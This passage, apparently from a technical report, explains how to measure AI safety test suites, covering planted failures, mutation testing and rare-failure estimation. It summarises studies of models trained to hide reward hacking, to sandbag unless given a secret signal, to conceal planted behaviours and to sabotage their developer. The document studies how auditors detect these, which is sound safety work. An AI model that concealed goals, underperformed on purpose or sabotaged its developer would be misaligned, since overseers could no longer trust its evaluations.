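Yu and colleagues examined one benchmark, AIR 2024, in more detail. Its risk categories come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, which gives the tests a firmer basis than most. But its main score is the share of requests the model refuses, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Such a model would be useless, and people who needed medical advice might turn to a worse source. A suite that rewards refusals should therefore also test whether the model answers harmless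 requests.

### Checking a pass rate

The simplest check is to test the model on prompts that its developers have not seen. People outside the development team should write them to cover the same dangers as the existing suite. In the retraining example, the model failed 10 of the old prompts and 70 of the new ones. Chance could shift the 70 by about 16 in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap. Each unseen set should be used sparingly, because engineers respond to its results and it gradually becomes another target. Unseen prompts also cannot rule out that a model behaves better because it recognises a test.

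It also helps to weight the results by what people use the model for. Yu and colleagues calculated that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they imply once researchers allow for how common each kind of request is. Here is an invented case, with half the tests about medicines and half about weapons. In use, 10% of conversations concern medicines and 0.1% concern weapons:

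| | Medicine tests failed | Weapons tests failed | All tests failed | Implied failures per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 9% | 5% | 1.1 |
| Model B | 9% | 1% | 5% | 9.0 |

The models have the same pass rate, but B's implied failure rate is about eight times as high. The last column is not a forecast, because test prompts are usually harder than ordinary ones. It also doesn't account for severity, and one failure on a weapons prompt could do more harm than thousands on medicine prompts.

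The most informative check is whether the failure rate in use changes when the pass rate does. S is too rare for this check, but more common failures of the same kind can be used instead. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations before the retraining and 10,000 after it, and the number of moderate failures falls from 100 to 75. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anything from a 44% fall to almost nothing. That range includes the 30% reduction on the unseen prompts but not the 90% reduction on the old ones.

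The result of one such comparison could be a coincidence, so the developer should repeat it for every release and record the predicted change before reading the conversations. If the pass rate keeps rising while moderate failures stay as common as before, there is little reason to think it tracks severe ones. If moderate failures do become less common as the pass rate rises, the evaluator still has to ask what share of severe failures has the same causes.

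## Measuring detection rates with planted failures

An evaluator cannot tell from a pass rate how many failures the tests missed, but can instead plant failures in a system and count how many the suite flags. This also avoids a long wait for failures to appear in use. A developer could plant 20 severe failures and run the suite on them within days, without exposing users to them.

Suppose people who did not write the suite make 20 flawed copies of a model, each with one defect that could cause severe harm, and 20 sound copies. They check that each flawed copy produces its failure, then shuffle all 40. Whoever runs the suite doesn't know which copies are flawed, or how many, and sets the threshold for flagging a copy in advance. The detection rate is the share of flawed copies that the suite detects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound copies that it flags. As in a backtest, a flawed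 copy counts as detected only if the suite flags it for the right behaviour.

Even a modest false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose the suite flags 16 of the 20 flawed copies (80%) and three of the 20 sound ones (15%). If one release in 20 has a severe defect, out of 100 releases the suite will flag four of the five flawed ones and about 14 of the 95 sound ones. Only 22% of its alarms will be real, so engineers may start to ignore them.

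### What 20 planted failures can show

If a suite catches 16 of 20 planted failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 56% to 94%. At a true rate of 56%, the suite would have a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or more, and at 94% it would have a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or fewer.

In the running example, developers ignore some warnings and some fixes fail, so the suite has to flag the faults behind 89% of S failures to halve S. A detection rate of 80% would cut S by 45% (0.8 × 0.56), with an interval from 32% to 53%. The result is therefore compatible with the promised halving and with a much smaller benefit. This calculation assumes that each planted failure represents an equal share of S. If the four that the suite missed represent the faults that cause most S failures in use, the benefit is smaller still.

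Even a perfect score on 20 planted failures shows only that the suite's true detection rate is above 86%, with 95% confidence, because a suite with a rate of 86% has a 5% chance of catching all 20. The suite would have to catch 27 in a row to show a rate above 89%, and 299 in a row to show a rate above 99%. Distinguishing a suite that catches 80% of failures from one that catches 60% takes about 80 planted failures for each suite, though fewer are usually enough if both suites are tested on the same ones.

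Software engineers call inserting faults into a program *fault seeding*, and they can also use it to estimate how many natural faults remain. Suppose the suite catches 16 of the 20 planted failures and finds eight natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, those eight are about 80% of the natural failures, so about 10 existed (8 / 0.8) and two remain. Estimating unrecorded incidents from two lists uses the same reasoning. The interval for the detection rate, 56% to 94%, gives a total between about 8.5 and 14. Chance also affects how many natural failures the suite finds, which raises the upper end to about 16.

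Running the suite several times on the same planted failure adds less information than planting more failures. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws that researchers had planted in 24 models that predict patients' outcomes. It audited each model three times and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). But the three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs provided only as much evidence as 24 would, and the 95% interval for the detection rate was 80% to 99%. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have raised the lower end to about 88%.

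### Mutation testing

Planting faults by hand is slow, so software engineers often automate it. In *mutation testing*, a tool makes many copies of a program, called *mutants*, each with one small change to the code. The tool might replace "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", or delete a statement. The suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the share of mutants it detects is its *mutation score*. A perfect score may be impossible because some changes have no effect on what the program does.

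A mutation score is useful only if tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues tested this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared a set of tests that missed it with the same set after a developer had added or strengthened a test to expose it. The improved set also detected more mutants for 73% of the faults. Of the other 95 faults, 32 would have needed better kinds of mutant. No obvious small change to the code would have imitated the remaining 63, about one in six of all the faults, and most of these were mistakes in the algorithm itself.

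The results at Google were similar. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) studied 1,502 bugs that developers had marked as high priority. For 1,043 of them (70%), mutation testing would have revealed a weakness in the tests when the bug entered the code. The developer would have seen a mutant that the existing tests missed but that the test written for the eventual fix detects. A coverage report would not have given this warning, because the existing tests already ran the faulty code. In a sample of 50 of the other 459 bugs, the researchers found no suitable kind of mutant for 23, which suggests that mutation testing could not have given a warning for about 14% of all the bugs.

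A warning would still have prevented a bug only if a developer had responded by writing a test that caught it. During code review, Google's tool shows developers up to seven mutants per file that their tests missed. The more often developers saw mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote and the fewer later mutants went undetected. But projects choose whether to use the tool, so part of the difference between them and other projects may come from the kind of team that opts in.

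These studies show that many real faults have mutants that resemble them. Just and colleagues also found that suites with higher mutation scores usually detect more real faults, with moderate or strong correlations. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argued that much of this correlation comes from the number of tests, since larger suites detect more mutants and more real faults. They drew thousands of suites at random from large pools of tests for C and Java programs. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and real fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

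Holding suite size constant may understate how useful mutants are, as Chen and colleagues argued about code coverage. Papadakis and colleagues also compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores to random suites of the same size. For faults where the difference was statistically significant, the top suites were more likely to detect the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in the C programs. For 40% of the Java faults, the improvement was not significant.

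The correlation is weak partly because most mutants have little to do with any particular fault. Papadakis and colleagues found that only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real fault they were studying. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) covers 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults. About half of the faults had a strongly linked mutant, but only a tenth of the mutants were strongly linked to a fault. A suite whose score rises from 80% to 90% misses half as many mutants, but it may still miss nearly as many real faults.

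A developer can apply mutation to the software around a language model, for example by deleting a safety instruction or switching off a filter, and check whether the suite detects the change. To plant a particular failure in the model itself, the developer usually has to train the model to have it. Changing one line of code can't do this, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

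### Models with a hidden flaw

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have trained to have a flaw. The term comes from the animals that biologists study in place of humans. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited weaknesses in the system that scored its answers during training (*reward hacking*), and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

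With three of four teams succeeding, the interval for the detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same flaw, so the experiment gives some idea of how much auditors differ but almost no idea of how many kinds of flaw they would find. It also gives no false alarm rate, because the teams had no sound models to audit.

Automated auditors make larger experiments possible. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an early agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, so the confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 35% to 93%. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and all had extra training to stop them confessing. An investigating agent based on Claude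 Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a grader counted a success if any of them was right.

When the agent could only chat with the target model and change its standing instructions, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. These continuations often revealed material from the target's training. Tools that examine the target's internal workings helped less, and some made the agent perform worse, partly because it pursued flaws that did not exist.

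These averages hide large differences between flaws. The agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations by chatting alone, but a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the first behaviour in only 37 investigations and the second in 41. A developer who planted only one of these flaws could conclude that Petri helps or that it hurts, depending on the flaw. A safety suite should likewise have a separate detection rate for each kind of failure.

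Succeeding in *AuditBench* is also easier than detecting a failure in practice. The agent knows that every model has a planted behaviour, and it gets ten guesses, nine of which can be wrong without penalty. The success rates therefore don't measure how often it would report a problem in a sound model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used both harmless models and models trained to sabotage Anthropic to test the company's pre-release audit. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. With so few models, the result shows only that the detection rate is above 37% and the false alarm rate is below 78%, each with 95% confidence. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, so the test also doesn't show how well the audit would detect one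 that had.

### Spotting deliberate underperformance

A model is *sandbagging* if it does badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, so that its developer thinks it safer than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of whether auditors can detect this. One team prepared five models. Two had learned to underperform by imitating a weaker model's mistakes, unless their input contained a secret signal. The other three did not sandbag but had features meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

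In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, question the models and use probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on correct answers, to see whether hidden ability emerged. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model's being a sandbagger:

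| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Sound, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
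| Yew | Sound, a small model padded to look larger | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. They caught a different one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. They also wrongly flagged all three of the other models in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase, the only model they said they were confident should be deployed was Cedar, which was a sandbagger.

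Taylor and colleagues caution that a test with one team and so few models cannot give a reliable detection rate. The sound models were also designed to mislead the auditors, so ordinary sound models should cause fewer false alarms. Limited time also affected the results. The auditors never trained Yew and did not train Oak on the hacking challenges, and a later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have corrected both mistakes.

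Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer may not need that proof, because training every model this way before measuring dangerous abilities can make the measurements more accurate without identifying which models were sandbagging.

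### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

If planted failures are easier to find than natural ones, a suite's measured detection rate will be too high. People may plant the failures that come to mind most easily, which are also the ones test writers think of. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to have one narrow flaw changes a small, recognisable part of it, while a flaw that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse. The size of the flaw also matters, as the only one the language model missed in the clinical study was the smallest of its type.

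Planted failures can also be harder to detect than real ones, which biases the measured detection rate downward. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real faults, while mutants were about as hard. This evidence is thin because, as Just and colleagues point out, only one of the programs contained real faults, and it had 38. Red teams that try to defeat the auditors, as in the sandbagging test, may also produce flaws that are harder to find than accidental ones.

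Planting a flaw can damage the rest of the model, which can bias an audit's results in either direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. These models scored 86% as high as the original model for conversation and 47% as high for natural-looking reasoning. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by a gentler method, which trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. One tool for reading a model's internal activity improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most, so the damage had apparently made the flaws harder for that tool to find.

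Evaluators can partly answer the realism objection by planting the same failure in several ways. *AuditBench* trained some models on invented documents that described the behaviour and others on example conversations, and it used two methods to train them not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of investigations of models trained with the easiest combination of methods and 22% with the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. A developer's detection rate could therefore more than double depending on which combination it chose. Developers should report the whole range across combinations and treat the lowest rate as the most cautious guide to natural failures.

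Outsiders should choose and plant the failures, because a suite's authors will tend to pick ones it can catch. In the clinical study, an audit script found all 24 planted flaws, but its design almost guaranteed this result. Other people can then check that the failures are fair. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers compare a published experiment with a copy containing a planted flaw, without knowing which is which. After choosing the sounder design, they learn what the flaw is and judge whether it is valid. Reviewers of a safety suite could compare replies from flawed and sound models in the same way, and reject any planted failure too trivial to count as severe.

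The most convincing check is to compare the suite's detection rate on planted failures with its rate on natural failures discovered later. In the earlier backtest, the suite flagged only two of the five past incidents that its writers had not known about. A suite that detected 80% of natural failures would flag two or fewer out of five only about 6% of the time. Five incidents are too few to prove that the planted failures were too easy to detect, but this result is reason enough to plant harder ones. Like a backtest, this comparison needs releases where nobody acted on the suite's results.

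Real failures that tests missed can also reveal weaknesses that planted failures do not. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and suspected there was more. It also thought that *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the results. A planted flaw that appears both in tests and in use would not expose this problem, so some planted failures should appear only when the model has no sign that it is being tested.

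Planting is especially attractive for catastrophic failure C, because an evaluator can build a model that would cause C and test the suite on it in isolation, without waiting for a catastrophe. But C has never happened, so there are no natural cases to compare with the planted ones. If the suite catches all 20 planted versions of C, it can probably detect failures like those 20, but nobody can check whether a real one would be like them.

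## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

Planted failures show whether a suite can detect a flaw, but not how often a model fails in use. Several statistical methods estimate that rate from far fewer trials than it would take to see the failures by chance. Before release, a developer can apply one of these methods to the model from before the suite ran, and again to the model with the repairs that the suite prompted. The ratio of the two estimates shows how much the repairs reduced the failure rate. The second model should exclude any repairs that engineers would have made without the suite.

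For severe failure S, it helps to split the rate into two parts. Suppose S can arise only when a user asks about a certain group of medicines, which happens in one conversation in 2,000, and the model then gives a dangerous reply one time in 10,000:

rate of S = 1/2,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 20 million conversations.

The first part depends on the users and the second on the model. If repairs cut the second part to 1 in 20,000, S halves. The first part cancels out of the ratio of S before and after the repairs, so the developer has to measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 20 million. Detecting the halving still takes about 68 failures, which means grading about 900,000 replies, split equally between the two versions of the model.

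### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces that number. The evaluator draws replies from a second model that fails much more often, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for having drawn it too often. For k replies, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model will write x, and q(x) is the probability that the sampling model will write x. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so anyone with full access to both models can calculate p(x) and q(x) by multiplying together each model's probabilities for the words in x.

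Suppose the sampling model gives a dangerous reply one time in ten. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 are dangerous, and each is 1,000 times more likely under the sampling model than under the original. Each therefore gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × (1/1,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably have produced no dangerous replies in 1,000 attempts.

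Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this on five openly available models and 313 harmful requests. They first showed why a single reply to each request is a poor test. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Across 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on single replies, but 63.9% with 10,000, a difference between the models that could not be seen from single replies.

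The 74% is a share of requests, not a failure rate. A request that draws a harmful answer on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of drawing at least one in 10,000 attempts, so a model that almost always refuses could still have a high share.

Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The same reduction would cut the 900,000 replies for S to between 45,000 and 90,000. At a hypothetical price of one cent per reply, the comparison would cost less than $1,000 and take days, whereas counting S failures in use takes five and a half years.

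The estimate applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by a factor of 100 or more. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the rewording with the highest probability. A developer that tests only one wording before and after repairing a model could therefore find a large improvement that few users would notice. The comparison needs to cover many wordings, weighted by how often people use them.

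Estimating such low failure rates also requires a reliable grader. Suppose a repair halves a model's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 replies to 0.5 in 10,000. If the grader wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 from either version, the estimates become 2 and 1.5 in 10,000, and the halving looks like a 25% reduction.

### When the sampling model fails in the wrong way

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates average to the true value over many repetitions. But a single estimate can be badly wrong if the sampling model fails in different ways from the original.

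Suppose one in a million of the original model's replies contains advice to stop a medicine and nine in a million contain advice to double the dose, for a true failure rate of 10 in a million. In the sampling model's replies, advice to stop the medicine appears one time in ten, but advice to double the dose appears only once in a million. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but each individual estimate will be far off. In 1,000 draws, the evaluator will almost certainly see only the first kind of failure and estimate a rate of 1 in a million, a tenth of the true figure. About once in 1,000 repetitions, a reply of the second kind will appear, and its very large weight will make the estimate about 900 times too high.

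Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often a model wrote insecure code before and after training meant to make it safer, the kind of comparison a suite's evaluator needs. For one coding task, the sampled failures included none of the trained model's failing programs, and two importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low. When the sampled failures included nearly all the forms that mattered, the estimates were usually close to the direct counts. An auditor who hasn't already counted the original model's failures can't tell whether the sample includes those forms.

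Their alternative is to adjust the model in steps until failures are common, measure the failure rate there, and extrapolate back to the original. They assume that the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line:

estimated rate = measured rate × e^(−s × d),

where d is the number of steps back to the original model and s is the slope, which they estimate from the sampled failures. If the measured rate is 12%, s is 2 and d is 5, the estimate is about 1 in 180,000. The result is sensitive to the slope, since a value of 1.8 would give about 1 in 68,000.

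With about 1,000 graded replies per batch, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. That is accurate enough to show that a failure has become ten or 100 times rarer, but probably not that it has halved. In the task where importance sampling did worst, direct counts showed about a 33-fold improvement from training, while the extrapolated rates implied a 125-fold improvement. In another task, direct counts showed an 80-fold improvement and the extrapolated rates implied 52-fold.

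Other methods published in 2026 reach rarer events or avoid the second model. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the rates of more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. They chose events whose true rates they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular words. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in one group, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the work of preparing the sampling model. Its precision was modest. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. Both models were far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants, and harmful medical answers are harder to recognise than particular words.

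In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) start from a finished reply and repeatedly rewrite its ending, favouring versions closer to the rare event. They demonstrated the method by estimating how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on their own events, it never produced an event rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

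*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking the event into a series of more common steps. If a reply must pass six stages to become a dangerous answer, and one in ten of the replies that reach each stage passes it, the probability of a dangerous answer is (1/10)^6, or 1 in a million. The evaluator can estimate each one-in-ten probability from a few hundred samples, copying the replies that pass one stage so that there are enough for the next.

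*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that draws every word from the original model. Suppose 1,000 replies are partly written and ten of them have started to recommend doses. The evaluator makes a total of 500 copies from those ten and keeps 500 of the other 990. The ten represented 1% of the probability, so each of their copies gets a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 25 of the copies end in dangerous advice and none of the other replies do, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.00002, or 1 in 2,000. At that rate, 1,000 replies sampled in the ordinary way would contain half a failure on average.

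The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator groups the unfinished replies, though a poor grouping makes it less precise. The evaluator can also change the definition of a dangerous reply afterwards and reuse the same samples. But the 500 copies share only ten beginnings, so they contain less information than 500 separate replies. The method helps little if a dangerous reply looks like any other until its last few words.

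### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

All these methods estimate how often a model fails on requests that the evaluator already has, but users will also send requests that nobody has tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how badly the model will do on the riskiest of these untested requests.

They first estimate the probability p that the model fails on each test query, which can be tiny even if the model never fails during the test. They convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the riskiest queries, *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line:

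ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Among n queries in use, the riskiest should score about as high as the one in n that scores highest, so they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting the score back gives the forecast probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The riskiest fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the tenth riskiest, which represents the top 1%, fails once in 100,000. A line through those two points has a ≈ −4.5 and b ≈ −15.6, and gives these forecasts:

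| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 12 |

A test with one reply per query would probably have shown no failures, yet the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will produce a failure about once in every 12 tries. If repairs lower the whole line, the developer can compare the forecasts from before and after the repairs. The second forecast should use fresh queries, because engineers may have trained the model on the first set.

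Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

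They also forecast the probability that at least one of n replies is harmful, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know about S:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. Errors that affect both versions of the model equally would cancel in a before-and-after ratio, but Jones and colleagues did not set out to measure such ratios. A developer should not rely on the method to distinguish a halved failure rate from an unchanged one.

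Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to estimate each query's failure probability. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to forecast the worst failures in the other 70%. The forecast was reliable, but the test was easy because the second group was only about twice as large and contained rewordings of the same requests.

### Why the forecasts are usually too high

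Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identified the sources of error in this method, one of which is chance in the test scores. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as if one query in 1,000 were that risky. On the method's logarithmic scale, the riskiest test query is on average closer to a 1-in-1,800 case. The tenth riskiest is misplaced much less, so the fitted line makes risk rise too quickly with the number of queries, and the forecast tends to be too high. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the conference version of the analysis, calls this a bias in the "safety-favorable direction".

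The forecast can also be wrong because it assumes that risk grows in a straight line among the riskiest queries. If risk grows more slowly than that, the forecast is again too high, and if it grows faster, the forecast is too low.

The largest underestimates occur when the test set lacks a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 20,000 mentions a particular pair of drugs, and the model gives dangerous advice about them half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query. From a test without one, the developer would forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 queries fails one time in 12, but about five of those queries would fail half the time.

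Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates with real users' messages. They used one set of messages marked as toxic to forecast, for a larger set, the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, which they chose because it shows a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though the larger set had only eight times as many messages.

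The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two small experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. But to evaluate a test suite this way, a developer would have to give both versions of the model the same training, and the result would apply to those versions instead of the one it planned to release.

### The chance of a new kind of failure

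The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of what the tests have missed, and it works for both test results and incident records. If seven kinds of failure each appeared once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt shows a new kind is about 7 in 10,000. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the estimate to I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park and to a paper Good published in 1953.

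The reason is a short piece of algebra, which *Forking* (2026) gives for the words a model might write next. Suppose a kind of failure has probability p on each attempt. The chance that it stays unseen for n attempts and then appears on the next one is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 attempts is n + 1 times as large, because it could appear on any of them. Summing both chances over all kinds of failure shows that the probability of a new kind on the next attempt is the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in n + 1 attempts, divided by n + 1. With 10,000 attempts, using n instead of n + 1 makes almost no difference.

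Seven is a small count, so chance alone makes anything from about 3 to 14 in 10,000 plausible. Mathematical guarantees that hold for any pattern of failures are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses one that includes an allowance of about two percentage points for 10,000 attempts, which is 30 times the estimate. The estimate also depends on how reviewers define a kind. If they treat every wording of a dangerous answer as a separate kind, nearly all kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be far too high for the purpose.

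Software testers use the same reasoning to decide when to stop *fuzzing* (feeding a program many automatically generated inputs). *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through the program as a new species. If reaching a new vulnerability requires a new path, the chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper bound on the chance that it reaches a new vulnerability. This bound is useful even if the fuzzer has never found a vulnerability.

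For a language model, the bound is too loose to be much use for estimating S. At 7 in 10,000, about 35,000 of a release's 50 million conversations would contain a kind of failure that never appeared in testing. If only one in 14,000 of those were severe, those severe ones would account for all 2.5 S failures. Bringing the estimate down to the rate of S would take at least 20 million attempts. The estimate is more useful for checking whether a developer has stopped testing too early, or whether a new suite covers more kinds of failure than the old one.

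*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that the tests covered too few times, as well as those they missed. This is useful for language models because a single test of a situation can easily miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. A developer could require at least 100 attempts per situation and estimate what share of real conversations involves situations tested fewer times than that.

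The estimate also holds only if the next attempt comes from the same process as the earlier ones. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to an attacker whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. Someone who spends a month trying to make a model fail may find new kinds of failure much more often than estimated.

### Scoring estimates when underestimates cost more

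Before trusting a method with S, a developer should check its estimates against failures common enough to count. The result depends on how the developer scores the errors. If the true probability is 1 in a million, an estimate of zero has a smaller squared error than an estimate of 3 in a million, although zero is the worse mistake for safety. Scores based on the ratio of the estimate to the truth avoid this problem, but many become infinite or undefined when the estimate is zero, which happens whenever a method finds no failures.

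Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite. One setting controls how much more underestimates cost than overestimates. At one value of it, the penalty for estimating p when the truth is q is

ln(P/Q) + Q/P − 1,

where P is p + ε, Q is q + ε, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 1% of the true probability, the penalties are:

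| Estimate | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| Ten times too high | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 6.0 |
| Zero | 95 |

The penalty is also *proper*, which means that an evaluator who is unsure of the true value minimizes the expected penalty by reporting an honest best estimate rather than inflating the figure to be safe. The developer can allow for the uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model.

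The choice of penalty can change which method scores best. In tests on small models, Parulekar and Liu's method, a form of multilevel splitting, often did best when the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about the same. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when the penalty for underestimates was much larger. A developer should therefore choose the penalty before comparing methods, or it may choose the one that favours the method it already uses.

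A steady bias matters less than an unpredictable one when measuring a suite's effect. If a method triples every failure rate, the ratio between its estimates before and after repairs is still right. If it triples the rate before repairs but gets it right afterward, repairs that did nothing will seem to have cut failures by two-thirds. The developer should therefore also score how well each method recovers a known reduction, for example by applying it to two models whose failure rates the developer has counted directly.

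### Failures whose cause is missing from the tests

Jones and colleagues defend extrapolation on practical grounds. A developer cannot test billions of queries before release, and a test with no failures is little evidence of what will happen at that scale. A forecast at least uses how close the model came to failing. Searching hard for failures cannot replace the forecast, because a search may find failures that would never come up in use and miss others that would.

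The main objection, from Schwarzer and Niekum, is that no forecast based only on common queries can predict rare failures if a model's behaviour on common queries is only weakly related to its behaviour on rare ones. A better formula would not help, because the data don't contain the necessary information. Jones and colleagues accept part of this. They assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, forecast for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, and acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may change their approach in response to it.

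*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes studying a model's internal workings to estimate the risk without finding a single bad input. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active one time in 100. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. This estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption, because the probability could be as high as 1 in 100 if one cause activates all 20 features together. The group was optimistic about the approach but reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

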